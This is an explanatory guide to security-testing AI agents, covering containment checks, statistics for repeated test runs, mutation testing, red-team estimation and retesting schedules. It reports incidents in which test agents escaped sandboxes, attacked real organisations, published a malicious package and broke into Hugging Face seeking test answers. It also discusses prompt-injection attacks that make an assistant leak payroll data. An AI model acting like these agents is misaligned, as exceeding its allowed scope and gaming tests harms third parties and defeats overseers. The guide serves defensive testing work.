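The store should log every time somebody opens a file. If a held-back case leaks, the team can still use it as a regression test but should replace it in the held-back set.

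### AISI's 122 runs

A test harness gives an agent tools and a reason to misuse them, so running a test can cause real harm. In the summer of 2026, agents in several hacking tests attacked real organisations and people. The testers had switched off the models' built-in protections to measure what they could do, so these events don't show how often an ordinary office assistant would misbehave. But the same mistakes could happen in any test environment.

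AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, using seven models, that compared an old simulated network with a new one. The agents ran in virtual machines, isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave them open internet access, which a human attacker would have, so that they could download tools.

In ten runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

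AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools, and hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions. It acknowledges that it accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because its study of cheating, published four days before the first of these actions, described a model that ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. A mistake in the set-up had made that model's task impossible.

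A similar mistake contributed to the July incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going outside its limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs with the right instructions, so correcting the prompt wouldn't have been enough.

Nobody was watching the runs with a monitor designed for them. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

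#### The changes AISI made

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations after making three changes. It had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Testers must now justify internet access, which AISI had previously allowed by default in the simulated networks used for these tests. AISI had also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

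AISI also turned the incident, a failure it had encountered by accident, into a safe test for comparing models. It built a simulation in which agents could attack imitation software projects without touching live ones. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. In a variant whose instructions said that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. AISI acknowledges the test's main weakness, which is that the model may have detected the simulation.

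New environments can still have mistakes. In December, AISI reported on a simulated company network in which a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fault made the test easier than AISI had intended, but this time it didn't expose anyone outside.

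### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks for AI developers' hacking tests. Some of these networks had an unintended connection to the real internet. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs and three real organisations.

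In the first case, a fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it eventually encountered evidence that the system was real and continued anyway.

In the second, the fictional company's instructions for staff included installing a software package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the public Python Package Index, where programmers get shared code. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it wasn't, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment.

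In the third, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned roughly 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into a real company's application.

The testers had wrongly assumed that the network was closed and that their invented names belonged to nobody. The agent had no reliable way to tell that the network was open. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes a related case at OpenAI, in which the prompt told the models that they had no internet access, so GPT-5.6 Sol treated a real website as part of the exercise. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that a Meta model also attacked an outside service during a test by Irregular.

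Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one underlying problem in one scenario, according to SC Media. It fixed the problem, notified those affected, and described further work on set-up documents, sharing evidence and rechecking its environments. Its report doesn't give the total number of attacks on real systems, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the report as heavy on "marketing spin". OpenAI promised to review both how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, according to CyberScoop.

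### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of whether they could exploit software flaws. They were working in a sandbox with no open internet connection. It was isolated except for third-party software, hosted by OpenAI, through which they could install packages.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in this route, which OpenAI had assumed was safe, and used the flaw to get onto the internet, as Mondaq's *Houdini, Meet AI Agents* recounts. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break in. Checking that the sandbox's settings matched its design would not have caught the first flaw, because it was in the design.

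OpenAI paused some work with its most advanced models and added stricter isolation. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes training these models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape. OpenAI no longer relies on the sandbox alone, and it monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools.

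OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Replaying a known attack gives weaker evidence about the next one. But the monitoring also caught a new incident in September, when the isolation failed again and a model in training reached the internet through a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

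OpenAI also introduced a central way to stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an ID, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. Once staff or a monitor cancels the job, output stops within 35 seconds. If the checking service fails, every job stops.

### Checks before each run

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain a test. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, using credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. This advice and the summer's incidents suggest a short routine for the office assistant's suite. A script can run most of the routine and block the test run if a check fails.

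1. Try to get out. From inside the sandbox, attempt to reach an outside website, a DNS server and a public package store. Every attempt should fail unless the test needs that connection and somebody has approved it in writing.
2. Send a harmless message from the test mailbox and the test calendar to an outside address that the team owns. It should never arrive.
3. Look up every invented company, web address and package name. Addresses ending in ".test" are safest because nobody can register them, but they also look fake. Where realism matters, the company can register a plausible address itself.
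4. Confirm that all passwords and access keys are for test accounts only, and that they expire soon after the run.
5. Start from a clean copy of the environment, with nothing left over from earlier runs and no way for agents in separate runs to exchange messages.
6. Complete the task once by the intended route, to show that the agent doesn't have to break a rule to finish.
7. Read the prompt for false statements, such as a claim that the agent has no internet access when it does. State what is out of bounds, including contact with real people.
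8. Set off the live monitor with a planted forbidden action, and check that the alert reaches the person on duty.
9. Stop a trial run, time how long it takes, and confirm that the agent can take no further action.
10. Save the configuration, and compare it with the last approved one. If the model is new or the agent has a new tool, decide again whether the isolation is strong enough.

The first two checks test only the exits the team has thought of. OpenAI's package software would have passed an ordinary connection test. Before using a much more capable model, the team should therefore also have a red-teamer or another agent try to escape from an empty copy of the environment, with the live monitor on and somebody ready to stop the run.

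## Telling whether a control has got worse

If the company updates the model behind its office assistant, one clean rerun of the supplier case is weak evidence that the controls still work. The payroll file leaked in only three of the earlier 20 runs, so a single rerun would probably show no leak even if the update had doubled the failure rate.

Scores on whole test suites also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, repeating each set-up ten times unchanged. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero didn't remove the variation, and one agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent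 of the text, and these early differences grew into different ways of solving the problem.

Refusals also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different decisions on different runs. Some of this variation came from the judging model, and larger models may vary less.

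### What a series of clean runs rules out

Let *p* be the true chance that a control fails on one run of a case. If the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect another, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a long clean series unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean series falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

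For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/*n*, which is easy to work out in one's head.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a control that fails about once in 17 attempts. That upper bound applies only to the attack the team ran.

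When some runs fail, the team needs a range instead of a single bound. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a proposed method for regression-testing agents, mainly uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works fairly well with small samples. For three failures in 20 runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 5% to 36%. Reporting only "15%" makes the measurement look far more precise than it is.

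### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 2% success rate gives an attacker about a 40% chance in 25 tries. The 50 clean runs still allow a 5.8% success rate, which would raise that chance to 78%.

CAISI measured how repeated attack attempts affected the success rate against the agent it tested with AgentDojo. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

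Anyone who put the 57% average into the formula would get a very different answer, a success rate of practically 100%. The formula applies to one task at a time, and the tasks differed widely. Five invented success rates show how this can happen:

| Task | One attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 100% |
| B | 92% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 15% | 98% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
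| Average | 57% | 80% |

Tasks A to C usually succeed on the first attempt, so their success rates have little room to rise, and repetition can't help with task E. Almost three-quarters of the increase comes from task D, which a team might have dismissed as a minor problem after a single attempt.

The coding results from Bjarnason and colleagues show the same thing with measured rates. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. From that average, the formula predicts that it would solve 88% at least once in five attempts, but it actually solved 52.9%, because there were many problems it could never solve.

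Success rates based on different numbers of attempts can't be compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. The study's own method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

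Two versions of a control can also have the same average attack success rate on a single attempt but differ in how well they resist repeated attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models, the single-attempt average stayed close to 20% at all but the highest temperature settings. But raising the temperature gave more requests a small chance of success when they had previously had almost none, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose. A team should therefore calculate the success rate over repeated attempts for each test case before averaging across cases.

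The right number of attempts depends on the system. A stranger can send the office assistant dozens of emails with almost no effort, but an attacker who needs an employee's approval may get only two or three tries before somebody becomes suspicious. The formula also assumes that the attacker repeats the same attack, so someone who learns from each failure will do better than it predicts.

### Comparing two versions

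Suppose the old monitor let the payroll file out in 2% of runs, and the team wants to know whether a new one lets it out in 6%. With 20 runs of each, the team should expect about 0.4 failures from the old monitor and 1.2 from the new one. Even if the failure rate has tripled, the new monitor has a 29% chance of no failures in 20 runs.

To plan a better comparison, the team has to choose two error rates. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A test with 80% power detects a real rise of the chosen size 80% of the time. The approximate number of runs for each version is

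*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.06, this comes to roughly 370 runs of each version, or about 740 in total. The team would then expect around seven failures from the old monitor and 22 from the new one. If it tests only for a rise and ignores any fall, about 290 runs of each will do. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, and a rise from 2% to 4% takes more than 1,100 runs of each version.

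These figures assume that every run is an independent sample of the attacks the team cares about. Ten runs of the same supplier email provide less information than one run each of ten different emails, because an email that works once is likely to work again. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one case are. With ten runs per case and *ρ* = 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so the 370 runs become nearly 1,400. Testing both versions on the same cases recovers some of this loss, because differences in difficulty between cases affect both versions. But if the new monitor is worse at only one kind of attack, and the suite has one example of it, more runs of the other cases won't help.

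The cost of these runs varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, enough to detect a ten-point drop in each scenario, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. His own experiments used short tasks, and 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each.

If only the monitor has changed, the team can save money by sending it recorded forbidden actions directly instead of doing full runs. In the supplier case, the assistant obeyed the hostile email in 12 of 20 runs, so the other 8 never tested the monitor. Measured on forbidden actions alone, the same rise is from 3.3% to 10%, and detecting it takes about 220 actions for each version. If the assistant's model has changed, the team still needs full runs, because the new model may attempt different actions.

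### False alarms

If a team tests each case in a 50-case suite separately at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms from an update that changed nothing, and it will get at least one about 92% of the time. Engineers who keep investigating false alarms may start ignoring alarms.

The team could demand stronger evidence from each case by dividing the 5% threshold by 50. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting the rise from 2% to 6% in a single case then takes more than 800 runs of each version. Rerunning a case from scratch only after it raises an alarm takes fewer runs, and only about one false alarm in 20 will recur in the second test. The team must leave the first results out of the second test, since it picked the case for its bad results. It will also miss more real faults, because a fault that each test detects 80% of the time is detected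 by both only 64% of the time.

Checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as they look significant can also cause false alarms. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that using a test designed for a fixed sample size this way raises the false-alarm rate above its stated level. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall rate to about 14%.

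A significance test doesn't help if the team has run each system too few times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment that compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons. The grader can also create apparent differences. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems fail equally often and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

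### Deciding whether to release

A single average is a poor basis for a release decision because some failures matter more than others. Suppose the old assistant never leaks the payroll file but sends a pointless email to a stranger in 40% of attacks, while the new one leaks the file in 2% and sends the email in 10%. If the suite has equal numbers of the two cases, the average failure rate falls from 20% to 6%, but few companies would prefer the new version.

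The team can weight each failure by its severity. If a payroll leak counts 100 times as much as a pointless email, the old version scores 0.4 and the new one 2.1, so the new version is now clearly worse. But nobody can show that 100 is the right weight, and enough small improvements could still outweigh a serious new fault. CAISI makes a related point about its five tasks, that a low success rate for mass theft of data is no reason to disregard it. Separate limits for the worst outcomes are therefore safer than one weighted score. For the office assistant, they might look like this:

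| Severity | Example | Hold the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The payroll file leaves the company | There is any confirmed failure, or the case has had fewer than 300 runs |
| High | One customer's details reach a stranger | The failure rate has risen significantly, or the upper bound is above 5% |
| Low | The assistant sends a pointless email to a stranger | The rate has risen by more than ten points |
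| Harmless twins | The accountant doesn't receive the agenda | The completion rate has fallen by more than five points |

The company should set these limits before it sees the results, or a product manager with a deadline may dismiss a failure that should count. It also needs a rule for unclear results. Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to the usual pass and fail, for cases where the runs don't support either verdict. The rule could require more runs or a named person's signature, so that an inconclusive result doesn't become a pass by default.

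A strict release rule will sometimes block an improvement. If the current version leaks the payroll file in 15% of attacks and its replacement leaks it in 2%, blocking the release keeps employees on the worse version. The company could release the new version with outside file-sharing switched off until it fixes the remaining fault.

### Stopping runs early

With a fixed sample size, a team may keep running tests after the answer is already obvious. Wald's sequential test, a method from the 1940s that Bhardwaj adapts for agents, lets the team check the results after every run without extra false alarms. It keeps a running score that compares how well two possible failure rates explain the results, such as the control's original 2% and a worse 6%.

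The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 3, because a failure is three times as likely if the failure rate has risen to 6% as it is if the rate is still 2%. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, because a clean run is slightly less likely at the higher rate. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the team raises an alarm if the score reaches 16 (80% divided by 5%) and accepts the new version if it falls to 0.21 (20% divided by 95%). Three failures in the first 15 runs would raise the alarm, while 38 clean runs at the start would end the test with the new version accepted. If the rate is still 2%, the test takes about 75 runs on average. But the team must already know the old rate, and there is a one-in-five chance of missing a rise to 6%. That chance is too high for a payroll leak, so critical cases need stricter limits.

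AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that ends a group of runs when the estimated rate is precise enough, or when more runs no longer make it more precise. It can also stop repeating individual cases that already have clear results. In nine trial settings, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% with little effect on the scores. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports a similar saving of 80% on a leaderboard of models that work with images and text.

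However, a team comparing versions of a control shouldn't use optstop's default settings. The tool stops when its estimate is precise enough, without testing whether one version is worse than another. The default target is an interval less than five percentage points wide, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). Rates of 2% and 6% are only four points apart, so their intervals could overlap. The tool has extra safeguards for rare events, but by default they apply only when the estimated rate is below 1%.

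Pilditch tested that safeguard on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it. None of the nine main settings involved rates below about 5%, so they provide little evidence about controls that rarely fail. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time.

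The team can set a narrower target and apply the extra care to higher rates. It can also try optstop in "shadow mode", where every planned run goes ahead and the tool reports when it would have stopped. The runs must be in random order, because starting with the attacks that are easiest to catch would make the control look better than it is.

### Weakening a control on purpose

More runs give more precise results for the cases in the suite, but they don't show whether those cases could detect a fault. Programmers check this with mutation testing, in which they make copies of a program, each with a small deliberate fault, and count how many of these "mutants" cause a test to fail. The share detected is the mutation score. Bhardwaj extends the idea to agents by altering their prompts, tools, models and the amount of text they can take in.

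A team can do the same to a control. For the office assistant, in a test copy with no access to real data, the mutants might be:

| Deliberate fault | Test that should detect it |
|---|---|
| The monitor ignores calendar changes | The recorded calendar change, sent directly to the monitor |
| The permission list admits one outside address | A direct request to send a file there |
| The approval step accepts everything | The calendar attack with a script that refuses every request |
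| The sandbox allows outside connections | A program that tries to contact a test server the team owns |
| The monitor skips one action in ten at random | The supplier case, with enough runs |

The simplest mutant is a monitor that is switched off, which the team already uses to check that its attacks work. The last fault in the table is harder to detect. The assistant obeys the supplier's email in about 60% of runs, so a monitor that skips 10% of actions but otherwise works perfectly will let the file out in about 6% of runs. A test of 20 runs will miss this fault 29% of the time, and a test of 50 runs will miss it less than 5% of the time. A team can use such mutants to check its sample sizes without relying on the formulas.

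If no test detects a mutant, the suite may lack a case for that fault. It's also possible that another control stopped the attack, and then the team needs to test the weakened control alone.

Bhardwaj also compares patterns in an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses, instead of only its pass rate. He reports that this had 86% power to detect changes in his experiments, where pass/fail results had no power. He is one independent researcher who tested only three scenarios, so other teams should confirm the result before relying on it. A change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that a control has weakened, but it is a good reason to run more tests.

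Mutation testing covers only faults that somebody thought to introduce, so a suite could detect every mutant in the table and still miss an attack through a tool that nobody considered.

### Comparing the suite with a fresh red team

To look for faults the maintainers haven't imagined, the company can bring in testers who have never seen the suite. They attack the current version of the control for a fixed time, perhaps a week. For each confirmed weakness, the maintainers then check whether an existing test fails because of it.

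Suppose the testers find 12 weaknesses, and the suite had already exposed nine of them. The suite's detection rate is 75%, but with only 12 findings the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The three missed weaknesses are more useful than the percentage. If all three involve shared documents, the team knows to add tests that cover shared documents.

Repeating the exercise helps to explain a falling failure rate. If attacks in the suite succeed less often and fresh testers also take longer to find a weakness, the controls have probably improved. If the testers find one as quickly as before, the suite has probably gone stale. CAISI made this kind of comparison when it tried new attacks on an unchanged model, and the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The company should give each group of testers the same time, access and tools, though it can't fully equalise their skill.

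### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Two red teams working separately can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are tagged. *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, a 2018 paper on networks of cause and effect, notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

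Say one team finds 20 weaknesses in the office assistant and another finds 15, with six in common. The first team had found six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is 20/0.4, or 50. In general, the estimate is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 29 different weaknesses, so about 21 remain, for a total of about 50. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the small number of weaknesses that both teams found. Four shared findings would have given an estimated total of 75, and eight would have given about 38. The team also needs a consistent rule for when two findings count as the same weakness, such as whether one repair would fix both.

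The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. These assumptions rarely hold for red teams. They read the same papers, use the same tools and try the same well-known tricks, so they find many of the same weaknesses. The extra overlap makes the estimate too low.

For example, suppose the assistant has 100 weaknesses, 20 of them easy to find with common methods and 80 hard. The first team finds 12 easy ones and eight hard ones, and the second finds nine easy and six hard. On average, the two teams will have 5.4 easy ones and 0.6 hard ones in common, or six in all. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is again 50, half the true number.

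Using teams with different backgrounds and tools reduces this error. But if the company tells one team to attack email and the other to attack the calendar, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Both teams should have the same scope and should not communicate until they finish. Since shared methods are the more common problem, the company should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

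One long series of automated attacks can give a similar estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species, in which the rate of new discoveries shows how much remains to find. A standard estimate of the chance that the next find is new is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of finds. If an automated attacker succeeds 500 times against the office assistant and exposes ten of the weaknesses only once, its next success has about a 2% chance of revealing a new one.

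That 2% applies only if the attacker keeps searching in the same way. A program that only rewrites emails may stop finding new weaknesses while the calendar is still easy to attack.

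## When to rerun, add, rotate and retire tests

Suppose the office assistant's team adds ten new attacks, drops eight old ones and installs a new monitor in the same week. The attack success rate will probably change, and nobody will know why. The team can avoid most of this confusion by treating reruns, additions, rotation and retirement as separate decisions, each with its own rule:

| Decision | Rule |
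|---|---|
| Rerun a case | Something that could affect its result has changed, or the last result is older than an agreed limit |
| Add a case | Somebody has confirmed a weakness, and no existing case fails because of it |
| Rotate a case out of the set of new attacks | The people who build the system have seen its text, or every recent version gets the same result |
| Retire a case | It can no longer fail for the right reason, or another case detects everything it does |

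### What should trigger a rerun

The strictest published rule is in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* from MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks. Any change that affects a system's end-to-end workflow makes it a different system for the purposes of the benchmark. Under that rule, the office assistant's old results no longer apply whenever the company edits the assistant's prompt.

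Few teams have the resources to rerun every test after every edit, but they can choose cases by what the edit affects. A new entry in the permission list requires rerunning the direct permission tests and any case that relies on that permission. Adding a tool has wider effects, because every tool's description is part of the model's input, and the model may behave differently even in cases that don't use the new tool. Changing the model affects everything except the controls that follow fixed rules.

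UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year of testing, suggests retesting after significant system changes, such as new tools or fine-tuning. It also suggests retesting after significant outside developments, such as new software for building agents or newly discovered ways around safeguards.

When somebody publishes a new attack method, a red-teamer first has to write it into a few existing scenarios, such as a supplier's email and a calendar invitation. If the attack works, the team confirms the finding and adds it to the test suite.

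### A schedule based on cost

Cheap tests can run often, while expensive ones need a particular reason or a date in the calendar. For the office assistant, a schedule might look like this:

| When | What runs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| After each change to the prompt, tools, permissions or a control | Direct tests of the fixed rules, plus five runs each of the critical cases and those the change affects | A control that has stopped working |
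| Every week, even if the company has changed nothing | The same critical cases | A large effect from a change by the model's provider |
| Before a release or a change of model | The full suite, including harmless twins and held-back cases, with enough runs to compare versions | A smaller rise in the failure rate |
| After news of a new attack method | A few existing scenarios with the new attack | Exposure to that method |
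| At set intervals, and after a major redesign | Human red-teamers who haven't seen the suite | Weaknesses that no case covers |

Five runs are enough to detect a monitor that has stopped working. The assistant obeyed the supplier's email in 12 of 20 runs, so without a monitor there is about a 99% chance that the payroll file would leak at least once in five runs. But if the failure rate had risen from 2% to 6%, there would be no leak in five runs almost three-quarters of the time. The full suite is therefore still needed before a release, even when the short set finds no leaks.

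AISI uses a similar arrangement, with three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that include some manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next. AISI says it is still an open question how well the less intensive tests predict the results of the more intensive ones, and the less intensive tests may miss problems. Human red-teaming therefore needs its own schedule, because a company that called in human testers only after a bad automated result would never learn about the weaknesses its automated tests can't detect.

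### How often is often enough

Published advice agrees on what should trigger a test, but says little about how long to wait between tests when nothing obvious has changed. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* is the most specific of these three:

| Source | Tests after a change | Regular tests |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | After significant system changes or outside developments | Recommends regular reassessment; names no interval |
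| Microsoft | After significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection | Every three months for high-risk agents, every six for lower-risk ones |
| AWS | Automated scans each time the company deploys the agent | Scheduled scans and human exercises, at a frequency that matches the risk; names no interval |

Microsoft calls its testing intervals a reasonable starting point but gives no data to support them. Published test results from Anthropic and other developers don't show how often to test either, because developers publish them with model releases, not at fixed intervals. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* leaves the interval to the customer. Microsoft and AWS both sell tools that run automated attacks, so they gain if customers test more often.

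A simple calculation shows what evidence a company would need. Suppose each exercise costs *C*, new weaknesses appear *w* times a year, and each causes an expected loss of *h* for every year it stays open. If the exercises are *T* years apart, find every weakness and lead to immediate repairs, a weakness stays open for *T*/2 on average. The yearly cost is then

*C*/*T* + *whT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*wh*)). With exercises at $20,000, four new weaknesses a year and a loss of $40,000 for each year a weakness stays open, the best interval is six months. If four times as much is at stake, it falls to three months. Microsoft's two intervals would both be right if its high-risk agents had about four times as much to lose and everything else was equal.

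These figures are invented, and few companies know the real ones. A team can gradually learn *w* by recording when each weakness probably appeared and when somebody found it, and can then adjust its schedule. Until then, the team should record that its interval is a judgement.

### AISI's plan for regular assessment

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes retesting part of the case for releasing a system. AISI wrote its five steps for safeguards that stop users from misusing a model, but they also suit an agent that outsiders might hijack:

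1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and on what assumptions. For the office assistant, this could be that no outsider who can send email or invitations can obtain payroll data.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. AISI includes "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. Looking after the test suite would count as one.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, such as red-team results and automated tests. Outsiders should either produce some of the evidence or assess it.
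4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks can defeat safeguards that were strong enough at release. The testing methods should improve as better ones appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI suggests sharing this justification with outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

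The last step means good results before release aren't enough. Without a plan to retest the assistant, the company can't justify saying the controls will still work in six months.

#### What happens when a later result is bad

A plan also has to say what the developer will do with the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could decide this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, the claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a chosen threshold.

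Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend getting past the safeguards. A model then estimates how much that delay would reduce real misuse. Let *Q* be the number of requests a person could make per day with no safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra days needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The chance of causing harm is then

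*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

Safeguards can make a person wait longer for the same help. A harmful project that needs 40 requests, at four a day, takes ten days without safeguards. If evading them adds 30 days, the project takes 40, and many people would give up. If a new jailbreak cuts the delay to two days, the total falls to 12. The developer combines these times with estimates of how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. This turns a red-team result into a new estimate of risk, which the developer can compare with the threshold.

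The developer follows three policies. It doesn't release the assistant if the estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, red-teamers keep attacking the assistant and look for jailbreaks that other people have shared or sold. If the developer predicts from the evaluations that the risk will cross the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check it by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month limit was short enough. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They prefer continuous evaluation, because a developer that tests only periodically has to estimate what happened between tests.

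The reasoning works less well for the office assistant. Misuse that takes weeks of work gives a developer time to respond, but a hijacked assistant can send out the payroll file within a minute of reading an email. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. Retesting can shorten the time a weakness stays open, but the company also needs live monitoring and a way to switch off outside file-sharing at once. It could decide in advance, for example, to switch off sharing whenever a red-teamer extracts the file with less than a day's work. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds like this would make decisions about release and access more transparent.

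### The core, the rotating part and the held-back set

No single set of cases can show a long-term trend, include the latest attacks and stay secret from the people who build the system. A suite therefore needs three parts:

| Part | Contents | When it changes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable core | Cases for the main harms, controls and routes into the agent, with fixed text and graders | Perhaps once a year | Whether old faults have returned, and the long-term trend |
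| Rotating part | Recent attacks from red-teamers, incidents, competitions and automated attackers | Perhaps every quarter | How the system handles current methods |
| Held-back set | Unseen cases of the same kinds | Whenever the builders see a case, or on a set date | Whether repairs work beyond the known cases |

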